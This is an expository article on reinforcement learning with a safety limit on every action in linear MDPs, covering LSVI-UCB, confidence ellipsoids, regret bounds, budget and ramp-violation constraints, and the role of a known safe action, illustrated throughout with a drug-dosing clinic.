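# Reinforcement learning with a safety limit on every action: linear models and known safe actions

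## Background: linear models, regret and confidence sets

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. Most algorithms can try any action to see what happens, but in medicine, driving or finance a single bad trial can do lasting damage. One branch of the theory therefore gives every action an unknown cost and forbids the agent from taking any action whose cost exceeds a fixed limit, even while learning. Much of this work assumes that rewards, costs and the movement between states are linear in known features, and its algorithms are modifications of LSVI-UCB, a method without a safety limit.

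A clinic testing a new drug is a simple example. Each patient comes for four weekly visits. At each visit, the doctor notes the patient's condition and sets a dose between zero and some maximum. The reward is the patient's improvement over the week. The cost is the severity of the side effects, which must stay below a limit. The doctor does not know in advance how the reward or the cost depends on the dose.

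### Episodes, values and regret

The standard model of such a problem is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and episodes of H steps each. Over K episodes the agent takes T = KH steps. At step h the agent observes the state s, takes an action a, receives a reward rₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. In the clinic example, each patient is an episode, each visit is a step, and H = 4.

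A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state and step. Its value function Vₕ^π(s) is the total reward that the agent can expect from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s. The action-value function Qₕ^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The values of the best policy, marked with a star, satisfy the Bellman optimality equations:

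Q*ₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + E[V*ₕ₊₁(s′)],  V*ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q*ₕ(s,a)

The agent earns no reward after the last step, so V* at step H+1 is zero. An agent that knew the rewards and the transition probabilities could start from that value and compute V* and Q* backwards to the first step. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q* in each state.

Regret measures the reward a learning agent loses because it does not know them. In each episode the agent loses the difference between V*₁ and the value of the policy it used, both taken at the episode's starting state, and regret is the sum of these differences over K episodes. If the agent never improves, regret grows in proportion to K. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. When there is a safety limit, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, compare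 the agent only with the best policy that respects the limit, so a doctor who withholds an effective but dangerous dose does not add to the regret.

### The linear model

With few states, the agent can keep a separate estimate for every state and action. The best possible regret then grows with the square root of the number of states, so this approach is unworkable when a state is a patient's full medical condition. Researchers usually assume a structure that lets the agent use experience in one state to improve its estimates for another.

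In a linear MDP, the model that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analysed, every state and action has a feature vector φ(s,a), a known list of d numbers. Transition probabilities and rewards are inner products of this vector with unknown coefficients, and Amani and colleagues added a cost of the same form:

Pₕ(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μₕ(s′)⟩,  rₕ(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θₕ⟩,  cₕ(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), γₕ⟩

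For patients in a given condition, let x be the dose as a fraction of the maximum and let φ = (1−x, x). The probability of each outcome next week is then 1−x times its probability without the drug plus x times its probability at full dose. The expected severity of side effects is weighted in the same way, so half the maximum dose gives an expected severity halfway between those at no dose and full dose. Real dose-response curves often bend, and capturing the bend would require a longer feature vector. An ordinary tabular MDP is also a linear MDP, with one feature for each state-action pair, so the linear model is at least as general as the tabular one.

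The assumption restricts the features, because the probabilities of all next states sum to one for any state and action. Summing the first equation over s′ gives ⟨φ(s,a), μ*⟩ = 1, where μ* is the sum of μₕ(s′) over all next states and does not depend on s or a. Every feature vector therefore lies on the same hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d−1. In the clinic μ* = (1,1), and the features form the line segment from (1,0) to (0,1). Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) apply this fact to the safe setting in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*. There, it means that we cannot make an action milder by shrinking its feature vector towards zero, because the shrunken vector leaves the hyperplane. We can only reach a milder action by moving along the hyperplane towards the features of another action.

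The model is useful because action-values are linear too. Substituting the linear forms into the Bellman equation for any policy π gives Qₕ^π(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), wₕ⟩, where wₕ is θₕ plus the sum over next states of Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)μₕ(s′). The agent can therefore describe the value of every action in every state with d numbers per step. It never has to learn the transition probabilities in full, which matters because μₕ can have infinitely many unknown entries when there are infinitely many states.

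Jin and colleagues concede that linear transitions are a strong requirement, but they prove that their algorithm tolerates small departures from it. If the true rewards and transitions differ from linear ones by at most ζ, the extra regret is of order ζdHT. This term grows in proportion to T, so its average per step does not shrink over time, but that average is small when ζ is small.

### Least squares and the confidence ellipsoid

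Suppose for now that the agent only wants to estimate one coefficient vector θ from noisy outcomes yᵢ = ⟨φᵢ, θ⟩ + noise. Regularised least squares chooses the estimate θ̂ that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty λ‖θ‖². The solution is

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ,  with Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

The matrix Λ, the Gram matrix, is a record of which directions in feature space the agent has tried and how often.

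An estimate is of little use for safety without a bound on its error. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, supplied the bound that this whole literature uses. With probability at least 1−δ, the true θ lies in the ellipsoid of all vectors v with

√((v−θ̂)ᵀΛ(v−θ̂)) ≤ β,  where β = R√(2 log(√(det Λ / det λI) / δ)) + √λ·B

Here R is the scale of the noise and B is a known bound on the length of θ. The radius β grows only as √(d log t), where t is the number of observations.

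Textbook confidence regions assume independent data, an assumption violated when a doctor picks each dose based on earlier results. The proof avoids this assumption. With the noise scaled so that R = 1, let M be the sum of the noise terms, each multiplied by its feature vector, and let G = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ. For any fixed direction v, exp(⟨v, M⟩ − ½vᵀGv) has expected value at most one, however the agent chooses its actions. Averaging over v drawn from a Gaussian distribution turns this into a statement about the length of M that includes a ratio of determinants. Markov's inequality then gives the bound for a single moment. Applying it at the first moment when the bound would fail extends the bound to all moments at once, which a safety guarantee needs because it must cover the whole run.

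The ellipsoid also bounds the error of every prediction. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the predicted outcome of an action with features φ is off by at most β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The square root is a weighted norm of φ that measures the agent's remaining uncertainty in that direction. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as an effective number of samples in the direction φ.

In the clinic example, suppose that λ = 1 and 99 patients have received no drug. Then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the weighted norm is 0.1 for a zero dose, about 0.5 for a half dose and 1 for a full dose. If 24 more patients then receive a half dose, the norm falls to 0.19 at half dose and 0.39 at full dose. The full-dose norm falls even though nobody has received a full dose, because under the linear model, data from moderate actions also give information about extreme ones.

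### Optimism in the one-step case

When H = 1, the linear MDP reduces to the linear bandit. In the clinic example, the clinic sees each patient once. With no next state to plan for, the model has no transition probabilities, so the features no longer have to lie on a hyperplane.

The agent still has to decide between the action that looks best now and actions about which it knows little. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues follow the principle of optimism. In each round the agent takes the action that would earn the most under the most favourable parameter in the ellipsoid. This amounts to maximising

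⟨φ, θ̂⟩ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

The second term is the exploration bonus. In the clinic after the 99 untreated patients, the bonus is largest at the full dose, so an optimistic doctor may well go straight to that dose, which a side-effect limit may forbid.

While the ellipsoid contains θ, the optimistic estimate for the best action is at least its true reward, and the chosen action's optimistic estimate is at least as high. The regret in a round is therefore at most the gap between the chosen action's optimistic estimate and its true reward, which is at most 2β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Each observation multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, and the determinant can grow only polynomially in T, so the values of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, each capped at one, sum to at most order d log T. By Cauchy-Schwarz, their square roots sum to at most order √(dT), up to logarithms. Multiplying by β, which is of order √d, gives a regret of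 order d√T.

### LSVI-UCB

With more than one step, an action also affects which states come later. Jin and colleagues note that a naive transfer of bandit algorithms to this setting gives a regret exponential in H. Their own algorithm, least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB), avoids this by working backwards through the Bellman equations, with a regression at every step. Before each episode it runs through the steps from H down to 1 and, at each step h, does the following:

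1. It forms the Gram matrix Λₕ from the features of all actions taken at step h in earlier episodes.
2. For each earlier episode it computes a target: the reward received at step h plus the maximum over actions of the current estimate Qₕ₊₁ in the state that followed.
3. It regresses these targets on the features, which gives a weight vector wₕ.
4. It sets Qₕ(s,a) to ⟨φ(s,a), wₕ⟩ + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a)), or to H if that is smaller, since no policy can earn more than H.

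The agent then plays the episode, taking the action with the highest Qₕ in each state. In the clinic, before a new patient arrives, the doctor re-estimates the value of fourth-visit doses from all past fourth visits, uses those values to re-estimate the value of third-visit doses, and so on back to the first visit.

The second step is the hardest to analyze. The error bound for least squares holds when the function Vₕ₊₁ behind the targets is fixed in advance, but here the algorithm has computed Vₕ₊₁ from the same data. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the bound for every value function that the algorithm could produce, using the covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate all of these to a given accuracy. Each such function depends on a weight vector and a d-by-d matrix, so the logarithm of the covering number is of order d². As a result, the radius β rises from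 order √d to order dH. The argument also requires the maximum over actions to always run over the same set, which is no longer true once the set of permitted actions depends on the data.

From there the proof resembles the bandit case. Working back from step H, an induction shows that Qₕ is never below Q*ₕ. The gap between the estimated value and the value the agent really obtains at step h is then at most the same gap at step h+1, plus a random term with mean zero, plus twice the bonus. Added up over all steps and episodes, the random terms contribute order H√T and the bonuses order βH√(dK). With β of order dH the total is, with high probability and up to logarithms,

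√(d³H³T), or equivalently √(d³H⁴K)

The number of states appears in neither the bound nor the running time. The running time does depend on the number of actions, because the algorithm computes each maximum by going through a finite list of actions.

### Better rates since 2019

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below order d√(H³K). LSVI-UCB's regret bound is larger by a factor of √(dH). Hu and colleagues (2022) claimed to close this gap with a new algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, but their proof contained an error in the construction of an auxiliary value function. Two other groups pointed out the error and achieved the optimal rate with correct proofs. Hu and colleagues then fixed their proof using a technique from one of those groups.

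That technique comes from He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, gives less weight to observations with a high estimated variance, which removes a factor of √H. To remove a factor of √d, the analysis splits the estimated value function into the true V*, which is fixed and needs no covering argument, and a remainder that shrinks as the agent learns. The algorithm also recomputes its value estimates only when the determinant of at least one Gram matrix has doubled, which keeps the class of possible value functions small. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022), in *VOQL*, independently reached the same leading rate. The newest refinement, *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026), gives a bound that depends on Var, the accumulated variance of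 next-step values along the run, instead of on the worst case. Var is at most of order H²K and is zero in a deterministic environment.

| Algorithm | Source | Regret, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | Jin and colleagues | √(d³H⁴K) |
| LSVI-UCB++ | He and colleagues | d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ |
| VOQL, rescaled to rewards of up to 1 per step | Agarwal and colleagues | d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶ |
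| VA-LSVI-UCB++ | *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* | d√(H·Var) + d⁵H⁴ |

The terms without K can dominate the bound. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set d = 5 and H = 4, the term d⁷H⁸ is larger than d√(H³K) until K reaches about 10¹⁶ episodes. For the 2026 bound, the corresponding figure is about 4×10⁸ in the worst case for Var. The optimal rate therefore matters only for very long runs, and for a clinic with a few thousand patients it gives no better guarantee than the older bound.

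Regret can also grow much more slowly than √K when the best action in every state is better than all others by a clear margin. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that LSVI-UCB++ then has an expected regret of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the smallest such margin. This result does not help the clinic when doses lie on a continuous scale, because doses very close to the best one are almost as good and there is no positive margin.

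The safe algorithms so far are based on the original method, LSVI-UCB. Amani and colleagues describe theirs as its safe version, and the regret bound that Roknilamouki and colleagues proved in 2025 still contains the factor √(d³H⁴K).

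## What a limit on every action requires

In the safe version of the linear MDP, Amani and colleagues give the agent a known threshold τ and require that in every episode k and at every step h

cₕ(sₕᵏ, aₕᵏ) ≤ τ

with high probability. This is the per-step constraint. The cost function cₕ takes values between 0 and 1, and after each action the agent observes only a noisy measurement of the cost. In the clinic, τ is the highest acceptable expected severity of side effects in a week, and a doctor who exceeds it at one visit cannot make up for this at the next.

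For each state and step, the constraint defines a safe action set, which contains every action a with cₕ(s,a) ≤ τ. A safe policy chooses from this set in every state, including states that rarely occur. If the agent knew the safe sets, the problem would be an ordinary MDP in which the available actions differ from state to state. The Bellman equations would still hold, with the maximum taken over safe actions only, and some deterministic policy would be optimal. The problem is hard because the agent has to learn the sets while taking only safe actions.

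### Mean cost, realised cost and randomised policies

Suppose from now on that the expected severity is 0 without the drug and 1 at full dose, and that τ = 0.5. Under the linear model, the expected severity equals x, the dose as a fraction of the maximum, so every dose up to half the maximum is safe.

The per-step constraint limits the mean cost of the chosen action. A half dose satisfies it, but an individual patient may still have side effects worse than 0.5, and about half of the patients on that dose will if the noise is symmetric.

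A stricter version limits the realised cost, which includes the noise. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study it in a one-step model of dosing. In their model a higher dose makes side effects more variable as well as worse. They require the realised cost to stay below τ with probability at least 1−δ in each round. If g(x) is the known response to dose x, c is the patient's expected cost at full dose and κ is the scale of the noise, it is enough that

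g(x)·(c + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ

In the clinic, g(x) = x and c = 1. With κ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the largest dose that meets this condition is about 0.34 instead of 0.5. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Dragazis and Pacchiano found substantially fewer violations with this limit than with a limit on expected cost.

A weaker version of the constraint averages over the agent's own random choices too. Amani and colleagues use it for their second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, whose policies assign a probability to each action. The cost averaged over these probabilities must be at most τ. Suppose the drug comes only as a full-strength tablet, so the doctor can either withhold it, with an expected cost of 0, or prescribe it, with an expected cost of 1. A doctor who tosses a fair coin for each patient has an average cost of 0.5, which meets the weaker constraint, yet half of the actions have an expected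 cost of twice the limit. Under the per-step constraint, the doctor could never prescribe the tablet. Limiting the average may be adequate for something like the load on a server, but in the clinic each action affects a different person.

In all of these versions, the cost depends on the current state and the action. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023), the cost also depends on the next state, and an action is safe only if the limit holds for every next state it could lead to.

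### Budgets for an episode or a window

The most common model of safety in reinforcement learning is the constrained MDP (CMDP), which limits the total expected cost of an episode. A limit of τ on each step's cost limits the total over H steps to Hτ, but a policy that stays within this total can still incur most of that cost in a single action.

The best policy under a budget may also have to be random. With one visit, a budget of 0.5 and a tablet that helps patients, the best policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to prescribe, since always prescribing exceeds the budget and never prescribing gives patients no benefit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) note in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the Bellman optimality principle can fail for this reason. The agent then cannot compute the best policy backwards from the last step, so Efroni et al. use linear programming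 instead.

Efroni and colleagues let the agent exceed the budget during learning, as long as the total violation grows slowly. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, uses only policies that stay within the budget, even during learning. The paper writes the constraint as a minimum total utility, which is equivalent after a change of sign. The limit still applies to an expected total, so mild weeks can offset a bad one.

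A looser safety limit does not necessarily make learning easier. For a budget, Kitamura and colleagues prove a regret bound whose main term grows as √(d⁵H⁸K), compared with √(d³H⁴K) in Roknilamouki and colleagues' bound for a per-step limit. An agent can check a per-step limit one action at a time, but a budget applies to the whole policy, which may be a nonlinear function of the features.

Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study limits between these two extremes, where every block of w consecutive actions must belong to a permitted set. With w = 1 this is a limit on each action, and with w = T it can express a limit on the whole run. One of their applications is a recommender system that must not show the same categories too often. The agent knows the permitted set from the start and learns only the rewards, so it can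 be certain of obeying the constraint.

A window also makes the permitted actions depend on recent ones. If the total dose over any two consecutive visits must not exceed 1, a dose of 0.9 allows at most 0.1 at the next visit. Hosseini and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which this dependence prevents the agent from switching from one repeated action to another without breaking the constraint, and every algorithm has regret proportional to T in the worst case. Under a per-step limit, the safe actions in a state do not depend on what the agent did before.

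### Limits relative to a baseline reward

Another group of papers sets a floor on reward instead of a ceiling on cost. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) assumes a baseline action whose expected reward is known to be at least b₀. The learner chooses a floor b below b₀, and the expected reward of each action must be at least b with high probability. The learner may therefore risk b₀ − b of reward in a single round to explore. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) sets the floor at a fraction 1−α of the baseline's expected reward. Both papers mention clinical trials, where no patient should receive a treatment much worse than the standard one.

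The best action always satisfies a floor on reward, because no baseline can earn more than the best action. The floor therefore restricts exploration without changing what the agent should eventually do. Moradipari and colleagues prove that their algorithm falls back on conservative actions at most order log T times, an improvement on the order √T in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis. When the limit is instead on a cost with its own unknown coefficients, the action with the highest reward may never be safe. In the clinic, the best safe dose lies exactly at the limit, so any remaining uncertainty about the cost makes a cautious doctor stop short of it.

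Later papers extend the floor to several learners. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025), a network of agents plays a common action, and the floor applies to the expected reward averaged over the network, so an individual agent's expected reward can still fall below the floor. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) imposes a separate floor on every task. The tasks share a low-dimensional structure, so data from one task improve the estimates for the others.

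### One course of treatment under each limit

Suppose a shorter course has three weekly visits, with doses of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and the expected severity at each visit equals the dose. The budget for the course is 1.5, and the limit for any two consecutive visits is 1. The expected improvement at dose x is 0.2 + 0.6x, which gives 0.32, 0.74 and 0.26 for the three visits. The clinic's standard dose of 0.25 has an expected improvement of 0.35, and the floor is 80% of that, or 0.28.

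| Constraint | Values to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of each action at most 0.5 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | Fails at visit 2 |
| Realised cost at most 0.5 with probability 95% (sufficient condition, κ = 0.2) | 0.30, 1.34, 0.15 | Fails at visit 2 |
| Mean over a randomised policy at most 0.5, if a fair coin chose between doses of 0.9 and 0.1 at visit 2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | Passes |
| Expected total for the episode at most 1.5 | 1.2 | Passes |
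| Total for any two consecutive visits at most 1 | 1.1, 1.0 | Fails at visits 1 and 2 |
| Expected reward at each visit at least 0.28 | 0.32, 0.74, 0.26 | Fails at visit 3 |
| Running total of expected reward at least 0.28 per visit | 0.32, 1.06, 1.32 | Passes |

The last row shows the older form of the baseline constraint, from work on conservative bandits that Khezeli and Bitar compare with their own. This form lets a learner use reward accumulated in good rounds to offset possible losses in risky ones.

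The high dose at visit 2 is far above the reward floor but violates the cost limit, while the low dose at visit 3 meets the cost limit but is below the floor. If more effective actions also do more harm, a reward floor does not protect against that harm.

### The ramp measure of violation

Some algorithms allow violations and bound only their total. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) defines both hard enforcement, where the limit holds in every round with high probability, and soft enforcement, where the total violation may grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

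The meaning of soft enforcement depends on how we add up the violations. In the three-visit course, the costs differ from the limit by −0.3, +0.4 and −0.4. These add up to −0.3, so the total shows no violation even though the second visit exceeded the limit. The usual remedy is to apply the ramp function, [x]₊ = max{0, x}, which replaces negative numbers with zero, before adding. The total violation is then 0.4, because the two cautious visits no longer offset the unsafe one.

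Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give the example of 100 episodes whose costs are alternately 1 below and 1 above the limit. The signed differences from the limit sum to zero, although half the episodes breach it. They apply the ramp to every step of every episode. Their agent has no known safe action, so it cannot avoid all violations, but for linear costs the ramp total grows only as H√(dK), up to logarithmic factors. They call this total "hard violation", although the enforcement is soft in the sense above.

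Signed sums are common in the theory of primal-dual algorithms, which multiply violations by an adjustable penalty weight. The weight rises after an unsafe episode and falls after a cautious one, so the policy can swing back and forth around the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain that reward losses can cancel too, because an unsafe policy may collect more reward than the best safe one. An algorithm can therefore have zero regret and zero signed violation while it is unsafe in every second episode. Müller and colleagues damp these swings with a regularisation term. They were the first to prove for a primal-dual algorithm that both ramp totals grow more slowly than K, and their proof covers finite sets of states and actions. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) obtains a bound without cancellation in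 a linear model by changing the weight update so that it accumulates only positive estimated violations.

These CMDP papers apply the ramp to the expected total of an episode, so costs can still cancel within an episode. The three-visit course totals 1.2, below the budget of 1.5, so its episode-level ramp violation is zero. If the next patient's total is 1.8, the signed violations of the two patients sum to zero and the ramp violations sum to 0.3. Neither sum reflects the first patient's dose of 0.9, which can be detected only by applying the ramp at each step.

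Even a step-level ramp total doesn't show how the violations are distributed. A total of 100 over 10,000 actions could mean that 100 actions exceed the limit by 1 each, or that all 10,000 exceed it by 0.01 each. Hard enforcement is much stronger because, with high probability, it keeps the total at zero for the whole run.

### What "with high probability" leaves open

With a per-step constraint, every action is safe as long as the confidence ellipsoid for the cost coefficients contains the true coefficients. If the guarantee has a failure probability of 1%, a run has at most a 1% chance of containing any violation. The theory does not limit the number or severity of violations in such a run. The 1% figure also depends on costs being linear and on the assumed bounds on the noise and the coefficients being correct. If side effects rise faster than linearly at high doses, the true risk may be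 much larger.

It also matters whether the probability applies to each round or to the whole run. Khezeli and Bitar define safety for each round. A constant risk of 1% per round allows an average of ten violations in 1,000 rounds. If the risk levels instead shrink over time so that their sum is at most δ, the probability of any violation in the whole run is also at most δ.

When the limit applies to realised cost, noise adds a risk that learning cannot remove. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore distinguish δ′, the chance that the confidence set for the cost coefficients is wrong, from δ, the chance that an individual outcome exceeds the limit even though the agent has estimated the safe doses correctly. With δ = 0.05, up to 50 patients in 1,000 may on average have side effects above the limit, however much data the clinic has collected.

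### When a budget is the better model

A per-step limit can be too strict when the harm depends on a total. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a short time as long as it does not drain its battery. A per-step limit low enough to protect the battery would also forbid these short bursts. If the drug works only in the second week, a doctor with a limit of 0.5 per visit can give only half the maximum dose that week, but a budget of 1.5 for the whole course would allow the full dose.

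A per-step limit can also be too lenient. Three doses of 0.5 satisfy it at every visit, but they are dangerous together if the drug builds up in the body and causes organ damage above a total of 1.2. A budget is the better model for quantities that accumulate, such as energy use or long-term toxicity, while a per-step limit is better when one action can do irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues point out that driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for having crashed into a wall.

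## The known safe action and what is lost without it

An agent can guarantee that its first action is safe only if it knows something about costs in advance. Most papers on the per-step constraint therefore assume a known safe action, which the agent can take whenever it cannot certify that a better one is safe. In the clinic, this action is a dose of zero, which the doctor knows causes no side effects.

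### Forms of the assumption

Amani and colleagues assume that for every state s the agent knows an action a₀(s) whose cost is below τ at every step. The agent also knows this cost, c₀, which may vary between states. The safety gap τ − c₀ is the room the agent has to try other actions. In the clinic c₀ = 0 and τ = 0.5, so the gap is 0.5.

For the one-step case, *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) makes a stricter assumption. The available actions may change from round to round, but they must always include the same safe action, with the same cost. The learner knows this cost and the action's expected reward, although the paper also explains how to adapt its algorithms when the learner knows neither.

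In some one-step models, the learner may choose the zero vector, which is known to be safe because linearity makes its cost zero whatever the unknown coefficients are. Pacchiano and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Moradipari and others that uses the zero vector as its safe action. The algorithm also requires the action set to contain a ball of radius τ/B around the zero vector, where B is a known bound on the length of the cost vector. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, every action in this ball has a cost of at most B·τ/B = τ, so the learner can explore the whole ball before it has any data.

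A linear MDP has no such action, because its features lie on a hyperplane that does not contain the zero vector. Roknilamouki and colleagues nevertheless assume that the safe action has zero cost, and point out that a translation reduces other cases to this one. If the safe action costs c₀ in every state, subtracting c₀ from all costs is the same as replacing the cost vector γₕ with γₕ − c₀μ*, since ⟨φ, μ*⟩ = 1 for every action. Costs remain linear, and the threshold falls from τ to τ − c₀. If c₀ varies between states, the agent must use the difference between an action's features and those of the safe action, and the new threshold also varies between states.

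One of Roknilamouki and colleagues' results also requires a small ball of safe actions around the known one. Every point of the hyperplane within a distance ε of the safe action's features must be the feature vector of an available action. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument again shows that all these actions are safe, because ε is less than τ/√d and √d is the usual bound on the length of γₕ.

In the clinic, the features of two doses x and x′ are √2·|x − x′| apart and √d = √2, so the expected severity changes by at most twice the change in dose. The doctor therefore knows, before treating anyone, that doses up to a quarter of the maximum are safe. The clinic does not satisfy the ball assumption, because a ball around the zero dose would include negative doses. In general, a ball cannot surround the mildest action unless all actions on the hyperplane have the same expected severity, because a linear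 function that does not fall in any direction from a point is constant. To use this result, a clinic would have to start from a low standard dose.

### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

Amani and colleagues and Pacchiano and colleagues both call knowledge of a safe action necessary, on the ground that the constraint applies from the very first round. In full, the argument for a linear MDP is as follows:

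1. The agent has to choose its first action before it has observed any costs.
2. At that point it knows only the general assumptions of the model, such as linearity and the bound √d on the length of γₕ. It can certify an action only if the action is safe for every γₕ that these assumptions allow.
3. If τ is less than 1, no action passes this test. The model also bounds the length of μ* by √d, so γₕ could equal μ*, and every action would then cost ⟨φ, μ*⟩ = 1.

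Assuming that every state has a safe action rules out the case γₕ = μ*, where the agent has none, but the agent can still choose an unsafe action if it doesn't know which one is safe. Suppose a doctor has two drugs, one harmless (cost 0) and one harmful (cost 1), and cannot tell them apart. If the doctor picks drug A with probability p, the risk of harming the first patient is p if A is the harmful drug and 1−p if B is. One of these is at least 50%, whatever p is. With N drugs of which only one is harmless, the worst-case risk is at least 1 − 1/N.

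The argument shows that the agent needs prior information about costs to certify a first action as safe. This information could be a known safe action, data from an earlier trial, or a much tighter bound on γₕ.

Roknilamouki and colleagues state that a safe algorithm needs at least one known safe action per state to achieve a regret that grows more slowly than K, and they cite Theorem 3 of *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. In the preprint of that paper, Theorem 3 is a lower bound on the regret of any safe algorithm, and the bound grows as the safety gap shrinks. The proof compares two environments that differ in whether one particular action is safe. Both contain other safe actions, so the theorem does not cover an agent without a known safe action. The paper makes the necessity claim elsewhere, in a brief remark that an agent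 cannot avoid unsafe states and actions in the first episode without a known safe subgraph, which is the paper's counterpart of the safe action. The claim is correct for hard enforcement, but it follows from the simple argument about the first action, not from Theorem 3.

### Why the safety gap must be positive

An agent can avoid violations by forever repeating a safe action whose cost equals the limit, but it cannot learn enough from that action to try others safely. Suppose the only dose the doctor knows to be safe is half the maximum, with an expected severity of exactly 0.5. A higher dose might increase severity, and so might a lower one if the severity score also picks up symptoms of the untreated disease. The doctor cannot certify any other dose as safe, and treating more patients with the half dose gives no information about whether severity rises or falls with the dose. If the full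 dose is safe and more effective, the doctor never finds out, and regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

Now suppose that the expected severity at half dose is 0.4, so the gap is 0.1. Since severity changes by at most twice the change in dose, every dose between 0.45 and 0.55 is safe. The doctor can estimate the slope by comparing patients at the two ends of this range, then extend the range in the direction that turns out to be safe.

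A smaller gap makes this slower because the doctor has to estimate the slope from doses whose difference is proportional to the gap. The number of patients needed for a given precision therefore grows as 1/(τ−c₀)². With a gap of 0.1, the doctor needs 25 times as many patients as with a gap of 0.5.

### When the cost of the safe action is unknown

Amani and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a₀(s) is safe but doesn't know its cost. Their algorithm needs the safety gap to compute its exploration bonus, so the agent first has to estimate the gap. It repeats the safe action and keeps the average ĉ of the observed costs. With probability at least 1 − 2/K, this average is within 2√(log K/n) of c₀ for every number of repetitions n up to K. The agent stops as soon as

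ĉ + 6√(log K/n) ≤ τ

At that point c₀ is at most ĉ + 2√(log K/n), so the true gap τ−c₀ is at least 4√(log K/n), and n is at least 16 log K/(τ−c₀)². The agent uses 4√(log K/n) as a cautious estimate of the gap. Since ĉ is also at most c₀ + 2√(log K/n), the agent must stop once 8√(log K/n) is no larger than the gap, which happens when n reaches 64 log K/(τ−c₀)². The estimate is therefore at least about half of the true gap.

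These formulas are for noise of scale 1. For noise of scale κ, the agent can multiply the margin in the stopping rule by κ, which multiplies the number of repetitions by κ². For 10,000 patients with the same condition and one visit each, log K is about 9.2 and the numbers are:

| Safety gap | Repetitions, noise of scale 1 | Repetitions, noise of scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 589 to 2,358 | 24 to 94 |
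| 0.25 | 2,358 to 9,431 | 94 to 377 |
| 0.1 | 14,737 to 58,946 | 589 to 2,358 |

With a gap of 0.1 and noise of scale 1, the trial ends before the doctor has finished estimating c₀, so every patient receives the safe dose. The procedure also assumes that a₀(s) is safe, and if it is not, the doctor finds out only by harming patients.

### A safe action for every state

The counts in the table are for a single state and step. A clinic with ten conditions and four visits would need 40 estimates, and it might never finish the one for a rare condition. With infinitely many states, the agent may never see the same state twice, so it cannot repeat a₀(s). Under the linear model, the cost of every safe action at step h depends on the same vector γₕ, so the agent can take the safe action in whatever state it reaches and estimate all the costs together by least squares.

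The safe actions themselves are harder to obtain. A known safe action for every state is a complete safe policy, which someone must have verified even for states that rarely occur. Amani and colleagues suggest using a company's current strategy or an action with almost no cost. This is realistic where doing nothing is always possible, as when a doctor withholds a drug or an app sends no notification. Driving has no such default, because braking hard is safe on an empty road but not in front of a lorry. In an experiment on Frozen Lake, a simulated grid of 100 squares with hazards, Amani and colleagues gave the agent a safe action for each square, but nobody could write out such a list for a car.

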